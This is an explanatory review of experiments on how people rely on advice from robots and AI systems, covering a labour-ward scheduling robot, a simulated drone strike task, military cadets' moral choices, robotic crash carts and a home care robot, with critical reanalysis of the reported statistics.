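A nurse on a labour ward can usually look after two patients, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating theatre. Nobody knows exactly when a patient will need a nurse to herself or how many more patients will arrive unscheduled, so an assignment that works now may leave somebody without a nurse in an hour. According to MIT News' *Robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor*, the resource nurse at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where the study took place, coordinates 10 nurses, 20 patients and 20 rooms at once.

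A computer can't simply search for the best schedule. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) model the ward mathematically in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, the longer journal version of the study. In their model, a 12-hour plan in ten-minute steps involves about 130,000 yes-or-no choices. The researchers also didn't know exactly what resource nurses were trying to optimise. Experts can usually list what they consider but find it hard to explain how they weigh each factor.

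Hospitals already had robots that delivered supplies, but somebody had to give them each task, which on a busy ward would be one more job for the resource nurse. Staff nurses need less direction because they understand what patients need and act on it. The researchers wanted a robot that could take similar initiative, but they worried that it would make poor decisions without oversight. They also cite decades of research in which people who supervised highly automated systems lost track of the situation and performed worse. They therefore designed a robot that suggests an assignment and leaves the decision to the nurse.

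An earlier assistant called PTIME scheduled meetings for office workers. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, report that after about a decade of work, people accepted only 60% of its suggestions. PTIME's developers concluded that an assistant has to build trust and should support the way people already work rather than try to replace it.

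### Learning from the options that experts passed over

The robot's advice came from software that imitated experienced resource nurses. Seven of them made more than 3,000 decisions while playing a computer simulation of the ward for a total of two and a half hours, which represented 60 hours on a real ward.

For each decision, the software compares the assignment the expert chose with the others she could have chosen at that moment. An assignment combines a patient, a nurse and a room. The software describes each one by features such as the type of patient, the type of bed, whether the bed is occupied, and how many patients the nurse has.

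Suppose that a woman arrives in labour, that the expert has three options, and that only two features matter.

| Option | Patients the nurse already has | Room occupied (1 = yes) | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: free room, nurse with no patients | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B: free room, nurse with one patient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: occupied room, nurse with no patients | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The expert chooses A. Subtracting B's features from A's gives (−1, 0), and subtracting C's from A's gives (0, −1). The software labels both differences 1, for "preferred". It also subtracts A's features from B's and C's, which gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and labels these differences 0. This one choice produces four training examples without the expert having to rank anything.

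The decision doesn't show whether B is better than C, because the expert chose neither. But if A is unavailable another time and an expert picks B over C, the software can add the difference (1, −1) with the label 1.

The researchers used these examples to train a decision tree, which is a sequence of simple questions about the features. For any two assignments $a$ and $b$, the tree predicts whether an expert would prefer $a$, in which case $f(a,b)=1$, or not, in which case $f(a,b)=0$. The software then recommends the assignment that wins the most comparisons:

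$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_b f(a,b).$$

When the three options come up again, A beats both of the others and B beats C, so the software recommends A.

The tree compares only two assignments at a time, so it still works when the number of rooms or nurses changes. It also needs little training data. In tests on artificial scheduling problems, Gombolay and colleagues trained it on 15 schedules by a simulated expert who made mistakes 20% of the time. It still averaged at least 90% accuracy, both in choosing the right task and in identifying when to do nothing.

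One weakness of this method is that it learns what experts do, which isn't necessarily best for patients. Experts also disagree, and a single tree has to average over their habits. In a follow-up paper, *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to learn each expert's strategy separately.

### Four trials with good and bad advice

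The 2016 paper reported on 17 physicians and nurses. The journal version raised the number to 24, and the results below are for all 24. None of them had helped train the software.

Participants played the resource nurse in four ten-minute trials of the simulation, each representing about four hours on the ward. From time to time, an adviser interrupted with a recommendation about a room or a nurse. In two trials the adviser was a Nao, a small humanoid robot that gestured as it spoke, and in the other two it was the computer. Both used the same synthetic male voice and the same text in a pop-up box. Participants had to wait for the voice to finish before clicking a button to accept or reject the advice.

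Participants got good advice in one trial with each adviser and bad advice in the other, but didn't know which was which. To produce bad advice, the researchers had the software recommend the assignment that won the fewest comparisons. In the example this is C, which puts the patient in an occupied room. Since anyone would notice that, the software sometimes considered only possible assignments, so the worst one was more like B. The researchers chose between these two kinds of bad advice at random.

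Each participant had two trials of good advice followed by two of bad, or the reverse. The table shows how many recommendations participants got wrong.

| Trial | Good advice rejected: robot | Good advice rejected: computer | Bad advice accepted: robot | Bad advice accepted: computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 54 | 7 of 43 | 9 of 51 | 5 of 48 |
| 2 | 2 of 51 | 7 of 57 | 5 of 52 | 4 of 60 |
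| 3 (quality has just changed) | 7 of 56 | 9 of 50 | 7 of 49 | 9 of 51 |
| 4 | 3 of 47 | 4 of 53 | 5 of 52 | 3 of 55 |
| All | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 27 of 203 (13.3%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

Participants accepted 90.4% of the robot's good advice and rejected 87.3% of its bad advice. MIT News quotes CNN as reporting that staff carried out the robot's suggestions 90% of the time, which is wrong because that figure covers only the good advice. Participants accepted 52% of all the robot's suggestions, which was about right because half of them were bad.

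Neither difference between the robot and the computer was statistically significant, but 24 people aren't enough to rule out a modest effect. Even if we treat every recommendation as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in overreliance runs from 3 percentage points lower with the robot to 9 points higher. (One table in the journal paper swaps the labels "Type I" and "Type II", which makes overreliance look lower with the robot than with the computer, when it was slightly higher.)

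### What happened when the quality changed

The researchers claim that the robot's physical presence improved performance after the quality of the advice changed. Participants accepted 6.7% of the computer's bad advice in the second trial and 17.6% in the third, which the researchers report as a significant increase. Acceptance of the robot's bad advice rose less, and the increase was not significant.

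This is weak evidence that embodiment helps. The significance test for the computer was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. In the third trial, participants made 18 errors in 101 recommendations with the computer and 14 in 105 with the robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Error rates with the computer just after the change were significantly higher than in a set of other conditions (p = 0.002), but that set included trials before the change, so the difference may partly reflect the change itself. The researchers had added seven participants after publishing a first result in the same direction, which makes a false positive more likely. Aldebaran Robotics, which made the Nao, helped fund the study.

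The table suggests a simpler account. Across both advisers, participants got 15% of recommendations wrong in the first trial, 8% in the second, 16% in the third and 7% in the fourth. They seem to have worked out in the first ten minutes whether the advice was generally good, then applied this in the second trial, even though they had a different adviser. When the quality changed in the third trial, their error rate returned to roughly where it had started, apparently because they had to work it out again.

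Trust also varied with the quality of the advice. Participants rated their trust at 5.17 out of 7 after good advice and 3.22 after bad advice, but gave the robot and the computer almost the same rating (4.22 and 4.16). Their trust matched their behaviour, unlike that of the people who followed the bad security chatbot while distrusting it.

Participants did like the robot more, rating it higher than the computer on 7 of 37 questions, such as whether it could be a friend, and lower on none. Their suspicion of the robot also varied less with the quality of its advice than their suspicion of the computer did. Gombolay and colleagues consider this tolerance of errors a good sign for the adoption of robots. It could equally be a bad sign, because people who are slower to become suspicious of a robot may also be slower to stop following it. This effect on suspicion was only just significant, on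 three of the 37 questions, so it may not be real.

### Why they could tell good advice from bad

The researchers suggest that experts are less easily swayed by a robot's physical presence. This is plausible, but the experiment included no novices to compare them with. Doctors have also followed wrong advice from language models, so expertise doesn't always protect people from bad guidance.

Participants could check the advice, which probably mattered more. The simulation showed which rooms were occupied and which nurse had which patients, so anyone who knew the job could spot many bad assignments without knowing how reliable the adviser was.

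On average, participants clicked about two seconds after the voice finished, although they could start thinking while they heard and read the recommendation. They took slightly longer over bad advice (2.35 seconds) than over good advice (2.05 seconds), but the difference wasn't quite significant. Such quick answers suggest that they mostly recognised bad advice without needing to reason it out. Locking the buttons until the voice had finished may have prevented some careless clicks, but the researchers didn't test a version without the lock.

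The simulation also made it easy to refuse. The researchers asked participants to use their own judgement, and rejecting advice took one click, the same as accepting it, whereas the laptop users in the chatbot study were told to act on the advice they received. In a hospital, refusing could have consequences. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that people interviewed about AI recommendations for medical emergencies liked having clear advice but worried about the legal position if they disagreed with it, especially if the recommendation went into the patient's record. A nurse with that worry might accept advice that she would have rejected in the simulation.

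### How hard the test was

The published results don't separate the two kinds of bad advice, so we can't tell how well participants did on the harder kind. If half of the robot's bad recommendations were impossible to carry out and participants rejected all of these, then they accepted 26 of the other 102, or about a quarter, which is twice the overall rate.

Even the feasible bad advice was the worst the software could find. A real system is more likely to recommend something that looks sensible but is wrong for a reason missing from its data. Gombolay and colleagues describe a similar test, with 15 labour nurses, in which this happened. One room had cardiac monitoring equipment, but the software's data didn't include it, so the software sometimes recommended another room for a patient with heart problems. The nurses knew about the equipment and rejected the advice. In that test they accepted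 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones.

The cardiac room also shows a problem with how the researchers counted errors. "Good" advice meant the advice that the software ranked highest, so a nurse who correctly chose the room with the monitor counted as rejecting good advice. Underreliance was therefore probably somewhat lower than reported. The researchers acknowledge that a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that advice is good, and they had obstetricians and other labour-ward staff review what the software had learned. But the acceptance rate still mainly measures how often one group of nurses and doctors agrees with software that imitates another group.

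Bad advice also came in blocks of two whole trials, so a participant who had just heard several absurd suggestions could reject the next one without much thought. That can't fully explain why people rejected bad advice, since those who got it in the first trial rejected 86% of it. But on a ward with a decent system, one bad recommendation might follow a hundred good ones, and by then nurses may have stopped checking. Researchers call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. Ten-minute trials with an adviser that is wrong half the time are a poor way to look for this bias.

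The experiment also didn't establish that the advice was useful. The researchers recorded clicks, response times and questionnaire answers, but they don't report whether the adviser shortened simulated patients' waits or made nurses' workloads more even. Because the experiment involved no real patients, it produced no data on patient outcomes.

### Three hours on the ward

After the experiment, the team took the robot to a real labour ward for a demonstration. In the simulation, the software had received perfect information about every patient, nurse and bed. On the ward, most of this information was handwritten on a whiteboard. The robot photographed the board, and the software divided the picture into cells and used neural networks to read them. In an earlier check, the software had identified about 84% of handwritten names correctly, so on the ward it proposed readings for a person to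 confirm.

The robot also no longer interrupted. A user pressed a button on a laptop and asked something like "Where should I move the patient in room 1A?" The software matched the question to one on a standard list, and the robot answered aloud.

Three people used the robot over three hours. They asked ten questions. Seven led to a successful exchange, and three failed because of background noise. Gombolay and colleagues don't say how good the seven answers were or whether anyone acted on them.

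A physician thought the robot might spread work more evenly, because in some hospitals junior nurses get the next patient while senior nurses keep only one. The other two users, a resource nurse and a labour nurse, saw it as a way of teaching the job. The resource nurse said that new nurses may not understand the job's constraints and complexities. Using it for teaching would give the robot to the people least able to notice its mistakes, and the experiment didn't test how they would respond, because everyone in it was already a qualified nurse or doctor.

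### Robots that prompt a resuscitation team

More recently, researchers have adapted the crash cart, the trolley of drugs and equipment that staff use when a patient's heart stops, to give advice. Staff often search through several drawers because the layout varies between hospitals. A robotic cart can show them the right drawer or remind them that a drug is due.

In *Help or Hindrance* (2025), Tanjim, St. George and colleagues tested such a cart with 84 people, who worked in teams of three or four to resuscitate a dummy. Thirty-nine had a clinical background, but 33 of those 39 had six months' experience or less. A researcher secretly chose the cart's prompts. In one condition, the cart named the drawer aloud and flashed its lights when a drug was due. In another, it used lights to show the drawer and spoke when a drug was due. In a third, it gave no prompts. Participants found the cart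 most useful and easiest to use when it named the drawer aloud and flashed its lights for the drug.

These teams had much less time than the participants in the ward simulation. In a pilot with 19 people, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and participants were often rummaging through the drawers before it had finished. The researchers shortened the prompt to "Drawer 1". Making people wait for the advice to finish, as the ward simulation did, would hardly be acceptable during a resuscitation.

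The cart's two kinds of advice also differ in how easy they are to check. If the cart names the wrong drawer, whoever opens the drawer will see that the item isn't there. A mistimed reminder to give adrenaline would be much harder to catch, because someone would have to remember when the team gave the last dose, and the reminder exists because people forget. The main experiment didn't include wrong prompts, so it didn't measure overreliance or underreliance.

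*Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) describes a trial of a robotic cart in medical training sessions. It says such carts are promising partly because robots are not susceptible to human error. Robots can still fail in other ways. For the dataset *RFM-HRI* (2026), researchers made a robotic crash cart fail on purpose, in a university laboratory and in a hospital, and recorded how people reacted and how they wanted the robot to recover. The participants included registered nurses and resident doctors. The healthcare workers had 10 to 15 years of clinical experience, far more than most of the clinicians in the 2025 experiment.

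## Robot advice on the use of lethal force

The nurses and doctors in the labour ward experiment could see on the screen that a room was occupied. People deciding whether to fire at a target often can't check advice this way, because they may have seen the target only briefly and may never learn who was there. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in a much simplified version of this position and had a robot give them random advice. When the robot disagreed with them, people changed their minds more than half the time.

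Armed forces already use software that helps to choose targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System in the recent war against Iran to get information to commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Although such programs are not robots, their users also have to decide whether to accept a recommendation. Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

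### Twelve targets and a robot that guessed

In the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants controlled a simulated armed drone that flew to 12 places. At each place they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick, which meant enemies, and four with a tilde, which meant civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant liked. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

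Participants answered "enemy" or "civilian" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered and rated their confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, they either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot disagreed with the first answer at six of the 12 places, whether or not the answer was right. Participants did not find out during the task which of their decisions were correct.

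The robot told participants that it could process this kind of image but was fallible, and that the final decision was theirs. In fact it couldn't process images at all, though it turned towards them as if looking. In a practice trial it agreed with whatever the participant said. UC Merced's own account, *Study* (2024), quotes later comments such as "I hope you are right" and "Thank you for changing your mind".

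To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of innocent civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that any enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians, so participants couldn't avoid doing harm by never firing. The researchers wanted a decision that felt grave and that people couldn't be sure about, and they didn't intend the memory test to resemble how armed forces identify targets.

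### How much accuracy the robot cost

The first experiment had 135 participants, mostly female students. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer in 98.8% of cases. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. Their decisions about whether to fire went against their first answer slightly more often, in 61.9% of cases.

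These figures also show whether people could tell when the robot was wrong. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, the share of right answers after a disagreement would have been

$$0.721\times0.417+0.279\times0.583\approx0.46.$$

The actual figure was about 54%, so people could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. In 100 disagreements, about 72.1 of the first answers would be right. Let $x$ be the number of right answers that people reversed and $y$ the number of wrong ones. Then $x+y=58.3$. The reversals reduced the number of right answers from 72.1 to 53.8, so $x-y=72.1-53.8=18.3$. This gives $x=38.3$ and $y=20$.

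| Per 100 disagreements | Robot wrong | Robot right |
|---|---|---|
| Person gave way | 38 | 20 |
| Person kept their answer | 34 | 8 |

So people gave way in about 53% of the cases where the robot was wrong and 72% of those where it was right. They made 38 errors of overreliance and eight of underreliance. (This assumes that their first answers were as accurate before a disagreement as before an agreement, which should be roughly true because the robot ignored accuracy.)

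Press coverage could easily make the damage seem worse than it was. UC Merced wrote that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the researchers measured the share of judgements that people changed, so someone who gave way three times out of six counts as 50%. UC Merced also wrote that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is true only of the targets on which the robot disagreed. Accuracy must have stayed at about 72% on the other half, so over all 12 targets it fell to about 63%. A loss of nine percentage points is still substantial, given that the advice contained no information.

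The second experiment took place online with 423 Americans, who were older on average and more varied. They reversed 67.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed, so the result was not limited to students in a laboratory with a robot. Their accuracy was 65% at first and 41.3% after disagreements. If they had reversed answers indiscriminately, about 45% would have been right, so 41.3% would mean that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. But Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to reverse right answers, as in the first experiment. The article doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the first experiment is a safer basis for estimating how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

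### Bodies, voices and confidence

The first experiment found no difference in how often people followed a robot in the room and a robot on a screen. In it, 66 people worked with RoboThespian, a humanoid 1.75 metres tall with a moving face and arms, while the other 69 saw the same robot projected at the same height. People rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of physical presence on how often people followed the robot, but the result makes it less likely that presence explains why people in the Georgia Tech corridor followed a robot that many people on screens had abandoned.

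The second experiment compared three robots on a screen. People reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the same humanoid and 68.9% of disagreements with a box that had cameras and spoke the same lines. The third robot was the same box, but after explaining the task it showed its verdicts in a text box and did not react to what people decided. People reversed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with it.

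The researchers conclude that humanlike behaviour modestly increases trust, but even this may be too strong. A gap of three percentage points between groups that each faced more than 800 disagreements could easily be due to chance, even if every decision were independent. The statistical result the researchers rely on compares decisions after disagreement with decisions after agreement, so it may come partly from the rare cases in which people changed their minds after the robot agreed.

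A box with a text display persuaded people almost as often as a talking humanoid did. Banning humanlike faces on military robot advisers would therefore do little to reduce overreliance in a task like this. A ban might help more when the advice is about people's intentions, because a humanlike adviser could seem better qualified to judge them.

Initial confidence made a larger difference. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Those who changed their answer were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have accepted the robot's answer without being convinced by it. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points, even though its agreement was as random as its disagreement. An operator who feels surer for no good reason may not look for other evidence.

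People who rated the robot as more intelligent also reversed their answers more often when it disagreed with them. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people thought the robot was competent and weren't merely conforming or deferring to authority. But people rated the robot after the task, so those who had followed it several times might have rated it highly to justify doing so. Better evidence comes from the box with the text display, which never thanked anyone for changing their mind or complained when they didn't. People reversed their answers nearly as often with the box, so social pressure from the robot can't have been the main reason.

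The experiments had no human adviser. People might have deferred just as often to a stranger who claimed to have seen the symbol, so the results don't show that people defer more to machines than to other people.

### Was it unreasonable to follow?

The participants overtrusted the robot in the sense that they thought it was better at the task than it was. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they were right 65% of the time and the robot was right half the time. But their belief may have been reasonable, because they had little evidence against it.

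Given what they believed about the robot, the participants were right to defer to it, at least if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. If someone who is right 72% of the time has an adviser who is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the adviser will be right in 78% of their disagreements. A participant who thought the robot was this good should have deferred nearly every time they disagreed, except when unusually sure of what they had seen. The participants deferred 58% of the time, mostly when they were unsure.

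Participants might have noticed that the robot disagreed with them too often. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the average participant on about 32% of targets, or four out of 12. This robot disagreed on six, which is only weak evidence of a fault. A robot that guesses would disagree on exactly six of 12 targets 23% of the time, and the 90%-accurate adviser would do so 10% of the time. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely should have ended up about 70% sure that the robot was guessing, but only if they knew how accurate their own judgments were.

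They didn't know this, and most of them thought they were bad at the task. Someone who believes they are right 60% of the time will expect a 90%-accurate adviser to disagree with them on five targets out of 12. Someone who believes they are guessing will expect six disagreements from any adviser, however good. So the people with the least confidence in their own judgment, who most needed to notice that the robot was useless, were the least able to.

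One better clue was that the robot disagreed with confident answers as often as with hesitant ones, whereas a good adviser will seldom disagree with answers that a person has strong grounds for. Someone who was certain about four targets and heard the robot contradict two of them had good reason to doubt it. But average confidence was 55 out of 100, so many participants can't have been certain about many targets.

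Most of all, the participants lacked a reason to think that the robot was good at the task. They had seen no record of its accuracy. They knew only that researchers had introduced it as a partner, that it said it could process such images, and that it conversed fluently. Holbrook and colleagues think participants could just as naturally have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it admitted it was fallible and kept disagreeing with them. It is reasonable to assume in a laboratory that a partner is there to help, but an officer deciding whether to kill people should first ask for test results and find out who tested the system and on what targets.

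Participants may also have seen killing a civilian as worse than sparing an enemy, despite the story about spared enemies killing civilians. In both experiments, they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". The researchers suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to refrain. This is somewhat reassuring about wrongful killing, but participants had just seen pictures of innocent civilians and of the damage from a drone strike, and they had unlimited time to decide. Soldiers under fire might instead be more susceptible to bad advice to harm.

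### Cadets who could check the advice

Holbrook and colleagues recommend repeating their work with trained people and more realistic tasks. Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers also give way to bad advice, though they used a different task and an adviser that was not a robot. In 2025, they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

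Each person had 10 rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft in each. After they answered, they usually got a recommendation that was right or wrong at random. The researchers told them it came from either an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. In the five easier rounds, they could check the recommendation by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong in those easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both figures are far below the 53% in the drone experiment, but they aren't directly comparable with it because they include rounds where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to switch. People's ability to check the AI's answers probably explains much of the remaining difference, as it seems to have done for the nurses.

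Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets more discerning. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They were right in 77% of practice rounds. The public was right in 52%, which is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability. The groups also differed in nationality and did the task three years apart, and many people used a chatbot for the first time in between.

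The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of the easier rounds, and concludes that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure seems to rest on a mistaken definition, because the researchers counted anyone who didn't switch answers as having rejected the advice. For the cadets, they analysed 516 rounds, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets got any AI advice. So the count apparently includes people who were right, heard the AI agree, and kept their answer. The true rate of rejecting correct advice could be much lower.

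Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference to how often either group switched.

### Warning people that the adviser can be wrong

The drone robot told participants that it was fallible, but this did not prevent overreliance. The warning may have reduced overreliance, but every participant heard it, so there was no comparison group to test this.

A warning like this probably has little effect. An adviser that is wrong once in a hundred times and one that flips a coin are both fallible, so someone who learns only that an adviser is fallible doesn't know whether it is more accurate than they are. They need to know that to decide whether to follow it.

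Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger warning on 131 people in Germany and online. Participants classified 216 pictures alone, then again on another day with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then dropped in steps to 45% before returning to 90%.

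All participants heard that the AI performed well but might make some errors. Half also heard that some errors could be obvious to people, that their intuition was a useful guide to the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Told to stay cautious | 44.2% | 14.9% |
| Told only about the AI's performance | 46.0% | 14.1% |

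The extra warning made almost no difference. After accounting for how well each person had done alone, Peters and Scharlau found that it reduced overreliance slightly at most and increased underreliance. Right advice was much more common than wrong advice, so people told to be cautious gained slightly less from the AI overall. The warning helped in only one of the four versions of the experiment.

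Participants noticed when the advice got worse. Their reported trust fell and stayed down after the advice recovered, but their performance with it returned to its earlier level. Here again, what people said about an adviser poorly predicted how they used its advice.

A warning may work better if people can see it when they decide. Peters and Scharlau cite one study in which a disclaimer before a conversation with a chatbot didn't change people's attitudes to its answers, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance. Similarly, in the evacuation simulations, a robot's apology changed behaviour only when people saw it while choosing an exit.

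The aircraft study used a more specific warning, describing the AI or analyst as having "undergone extensive testing" on this kind of task for some recommendations and as "still undergoing testing" for others. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for an untested one, while the young people in the public sample barely distinguished between them. So people with the right background will respond to a warning about how well tested an adviser is, information that a generic reminder of fallibility doesn't include.

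Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' confidence was justified. In real life it would be sensible to trust a tested system more, but in the experiment tested and untested advisers were equally likely to be wrong, so cadets couldn't use the label to tell good advice from bad. The label changed how willing they were to follow advice in general. Such a label is useful only if it is true, and an officer can usually check this only by asking the people who supplied the system.

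Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Another team used such measures successfully in a task about planning healthy meals. But the drone participants already had unlimited time to decide and had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and thinking harder doesn't help people recall a symbol they have forgotten. Letting people look at the evidence again, or telling them how often the adviser had been right on similar targets, would probably help more in a task like this.

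### Advice on whose lives to sacrifice

Each photograph in the drone task showed one of two symbols, so an answer was either right or wrong. Decisions about lethal force can also depend on value judgments, such as how many soldiers a commander should risk to protect civilians. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports an experiment on such judgments with 62 US military cadets, whose average age was 19.

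For three months, the cadets took a course in which they ran simulated military operations with an assistant. The assistant gathered intelligence, helped validate targets and analysed threats. Forty-one of the cadets worked with a Furhat robot, a tabletop head with a humanlike face, and the other 21 worked with a person.

At the end, each cadet read about an imaginary war and chose one of five options. In one, all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live. Another was the reverse, and the other three divided the deaths between the two groups. The fewest people would die under the option that killed only civilians. At first, about three-fifths of the cadets chose one of the three compromises.

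The cadets then read their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths and chose again. Thirty of the 62 (48%) changed their answer. The rate was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (20 of 41) or a person (10 of 21). Next, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again.

Sixteen of those 30 ended up exactly where they had started. The researchers say that the other 14 absorbed some of the new advice and made a lasting change. They did change, but nearly all of them must have moved past their original answer towards the advice they had just read, finishing more protective of civilians, because only one cadet in the whole study finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the beginning. There is almost no sign that the first recommendation had any lasting effect.

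None of this demonstrates overreliance. A researcher would have to know that the advice was wrong, and people who have thought carefully about war disagree about whether a commander should accept more deaths to spare civilians. The cadets who changed their minds may have been weak-willed, or they may have heard a consideration they had overlooked and given it proper weight. One gave a reason beyond deference, saying that they changed because the new option had the fewest deaths.

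The assistant's two recommendations pulled in opposite directions, and the cadets learned no new facts between them. If one of the five options was right, the two recommendations can't both have been the best advice, and at least one pointed away from the right option for any cadet who had already chosen it. Cadets who followed each in turn were responding to whichever consideration the assistant had mentioned last. That is worrying in itself, because whoever writes the recommendations can choose which consideration comes last.

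Even this is uncertain, because every cadet read the advice about total deaths first and the advice about civilians second. The second recommendation might have been more persuasive because it came last, or because cadets already believed that soldiers should bear the risks of war. Cadets might also have returned to their first answer if someone had merely asked them a third time. Several said they made their final choice because it was their original answer. Giving half the cadets the advice in reverse order, and giving another group no advice, would have separated these explanations.

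The groups were also too small to establish that robots and people are equally persuasive. The shares of cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation differed by one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 points in favour of the person to 27 in favour of the robot. Both groups received the recommendation in writing, so cadets didn't hear the robot speak or see its face as it gave the advice. One cadet with a human assistant couldn't remember who the assistant was. Since every cadet had spent three months with an assistant, the experiment can't show whether that time made any difference.

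### Blaming a robot for its moral advice

About half the cadets changed their answer, whether their assistant was a robot or a human, but their written comments were more critical of the robot. Several objected to it as a source of moral advice, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." One cadet called the human assistant an idiot, but no one in that group doubted that he could reason about morality.

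*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) found a similar split between trusting a robot's abilities and trusting its morals. Its 555 online participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine. The train would kill four miners unless a repairman switched it to a side track, where it would kill one. When the repairman asked for advice, a robot or human assistant told him either to switch the train or to leave it.

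Readers trusted the robot and the human about equally to be capable and reliable, but trusted the robot less to be ethical and sincere (3.7 out of 7, against 4.5). They also blamed the robot more, and the gap was largest when the advice was to leave the train alone (5.3 out of 10, against 3.4 for the human). These results leave out the 39% of readers in the robot groups who rejected the idea of blaming a robot. The readers were judging someone else's adviser, so the study doesn't show whether they would have taken the advice themselves.

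In a later experiment with 1,326 people, Hanson, Starr and colleagues found that people blamed decision-makers more when they ignored moral advice. The effect was strongest when a robot ignored a human adviser, whereas armed forces now mostly use machines to advise humans. If the effect also holds for an officer with a machine adviser, the officer has a reason to follow advice they think is wrong, much like the medical staff who worried about disagreeing with a recommendation on a patient's record.

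## Home robots that remind, warn and contradict

A home robot mostly gives advice on small matters, such as when to take a pill or whether someone has left the oven on. Unlike the nurses and cadets, its users usually have no training in the subject, and some may need the robot because their memory is failing. They can rely on it too much, by believing a wrong record, or too little, by ignoring a correct warning. Researchers have studied both errors, though nearly always in tasks where nobody could be harmed.

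### A pill at four or at five

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) asked what people do when a care robot contradicts someone's memory. Their 176 online participants each watched one of four videos of a Furhat robot that manages a family's medical records, appointments and medication. In the video, a user comes home from a mindfulness class and asks the robot to log it. The robot does so, then says it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the time as 5 pm. Participants imagined being the user and decided when to take the pill, if at all.

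In two of the videos, the robot gave the time without explanation. In the other two, which the researchers call high-transparency, it answered the user's doubts with a detailed explanation and its records. It mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account, and said the latest schedule listed 4 pm. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. The sociable version greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, expressed empathy and gestured as it spoke.

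Most participants believed the robot. Of the 176, 113 chose 4 pm, 53 chose 5 pm, one would have skipped the pill, and nine gave another answer. The table excludes the ten who chose neither time.

| Robot in the video | Chose the robot's time | Chose the remembered time | Share siding with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable, no explanation | 34 | 9 | 79% |
| Plain, no explanation | 27 | 13 | 68% |
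| Sociable, with explanation | 28 | 13 | 68% |
| Plain, with explanation | 24 | 18 | 57% |

Neither transparency nor sociability made a statistically significant difference to how often people sided with the robot. With an explanation, 63% of people sided with it, compared with 73% without one. But the study was too small to establish that explanations don't help, since the 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from 3 percentage points more people siding with the robot to 25 points fewer.

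The explanation changed whom people blamed. Without it, half the participants thought the most likely cause was user error, such as misremembering the time, and only 5% thought somebody else had altered the robot's information. With the explanation, 22% blamed the user and 35% suspected somebody else. Of those who blamed the user, 87% took the pill at the time the robot gave, compared with 34% of those who suspected somebody else.

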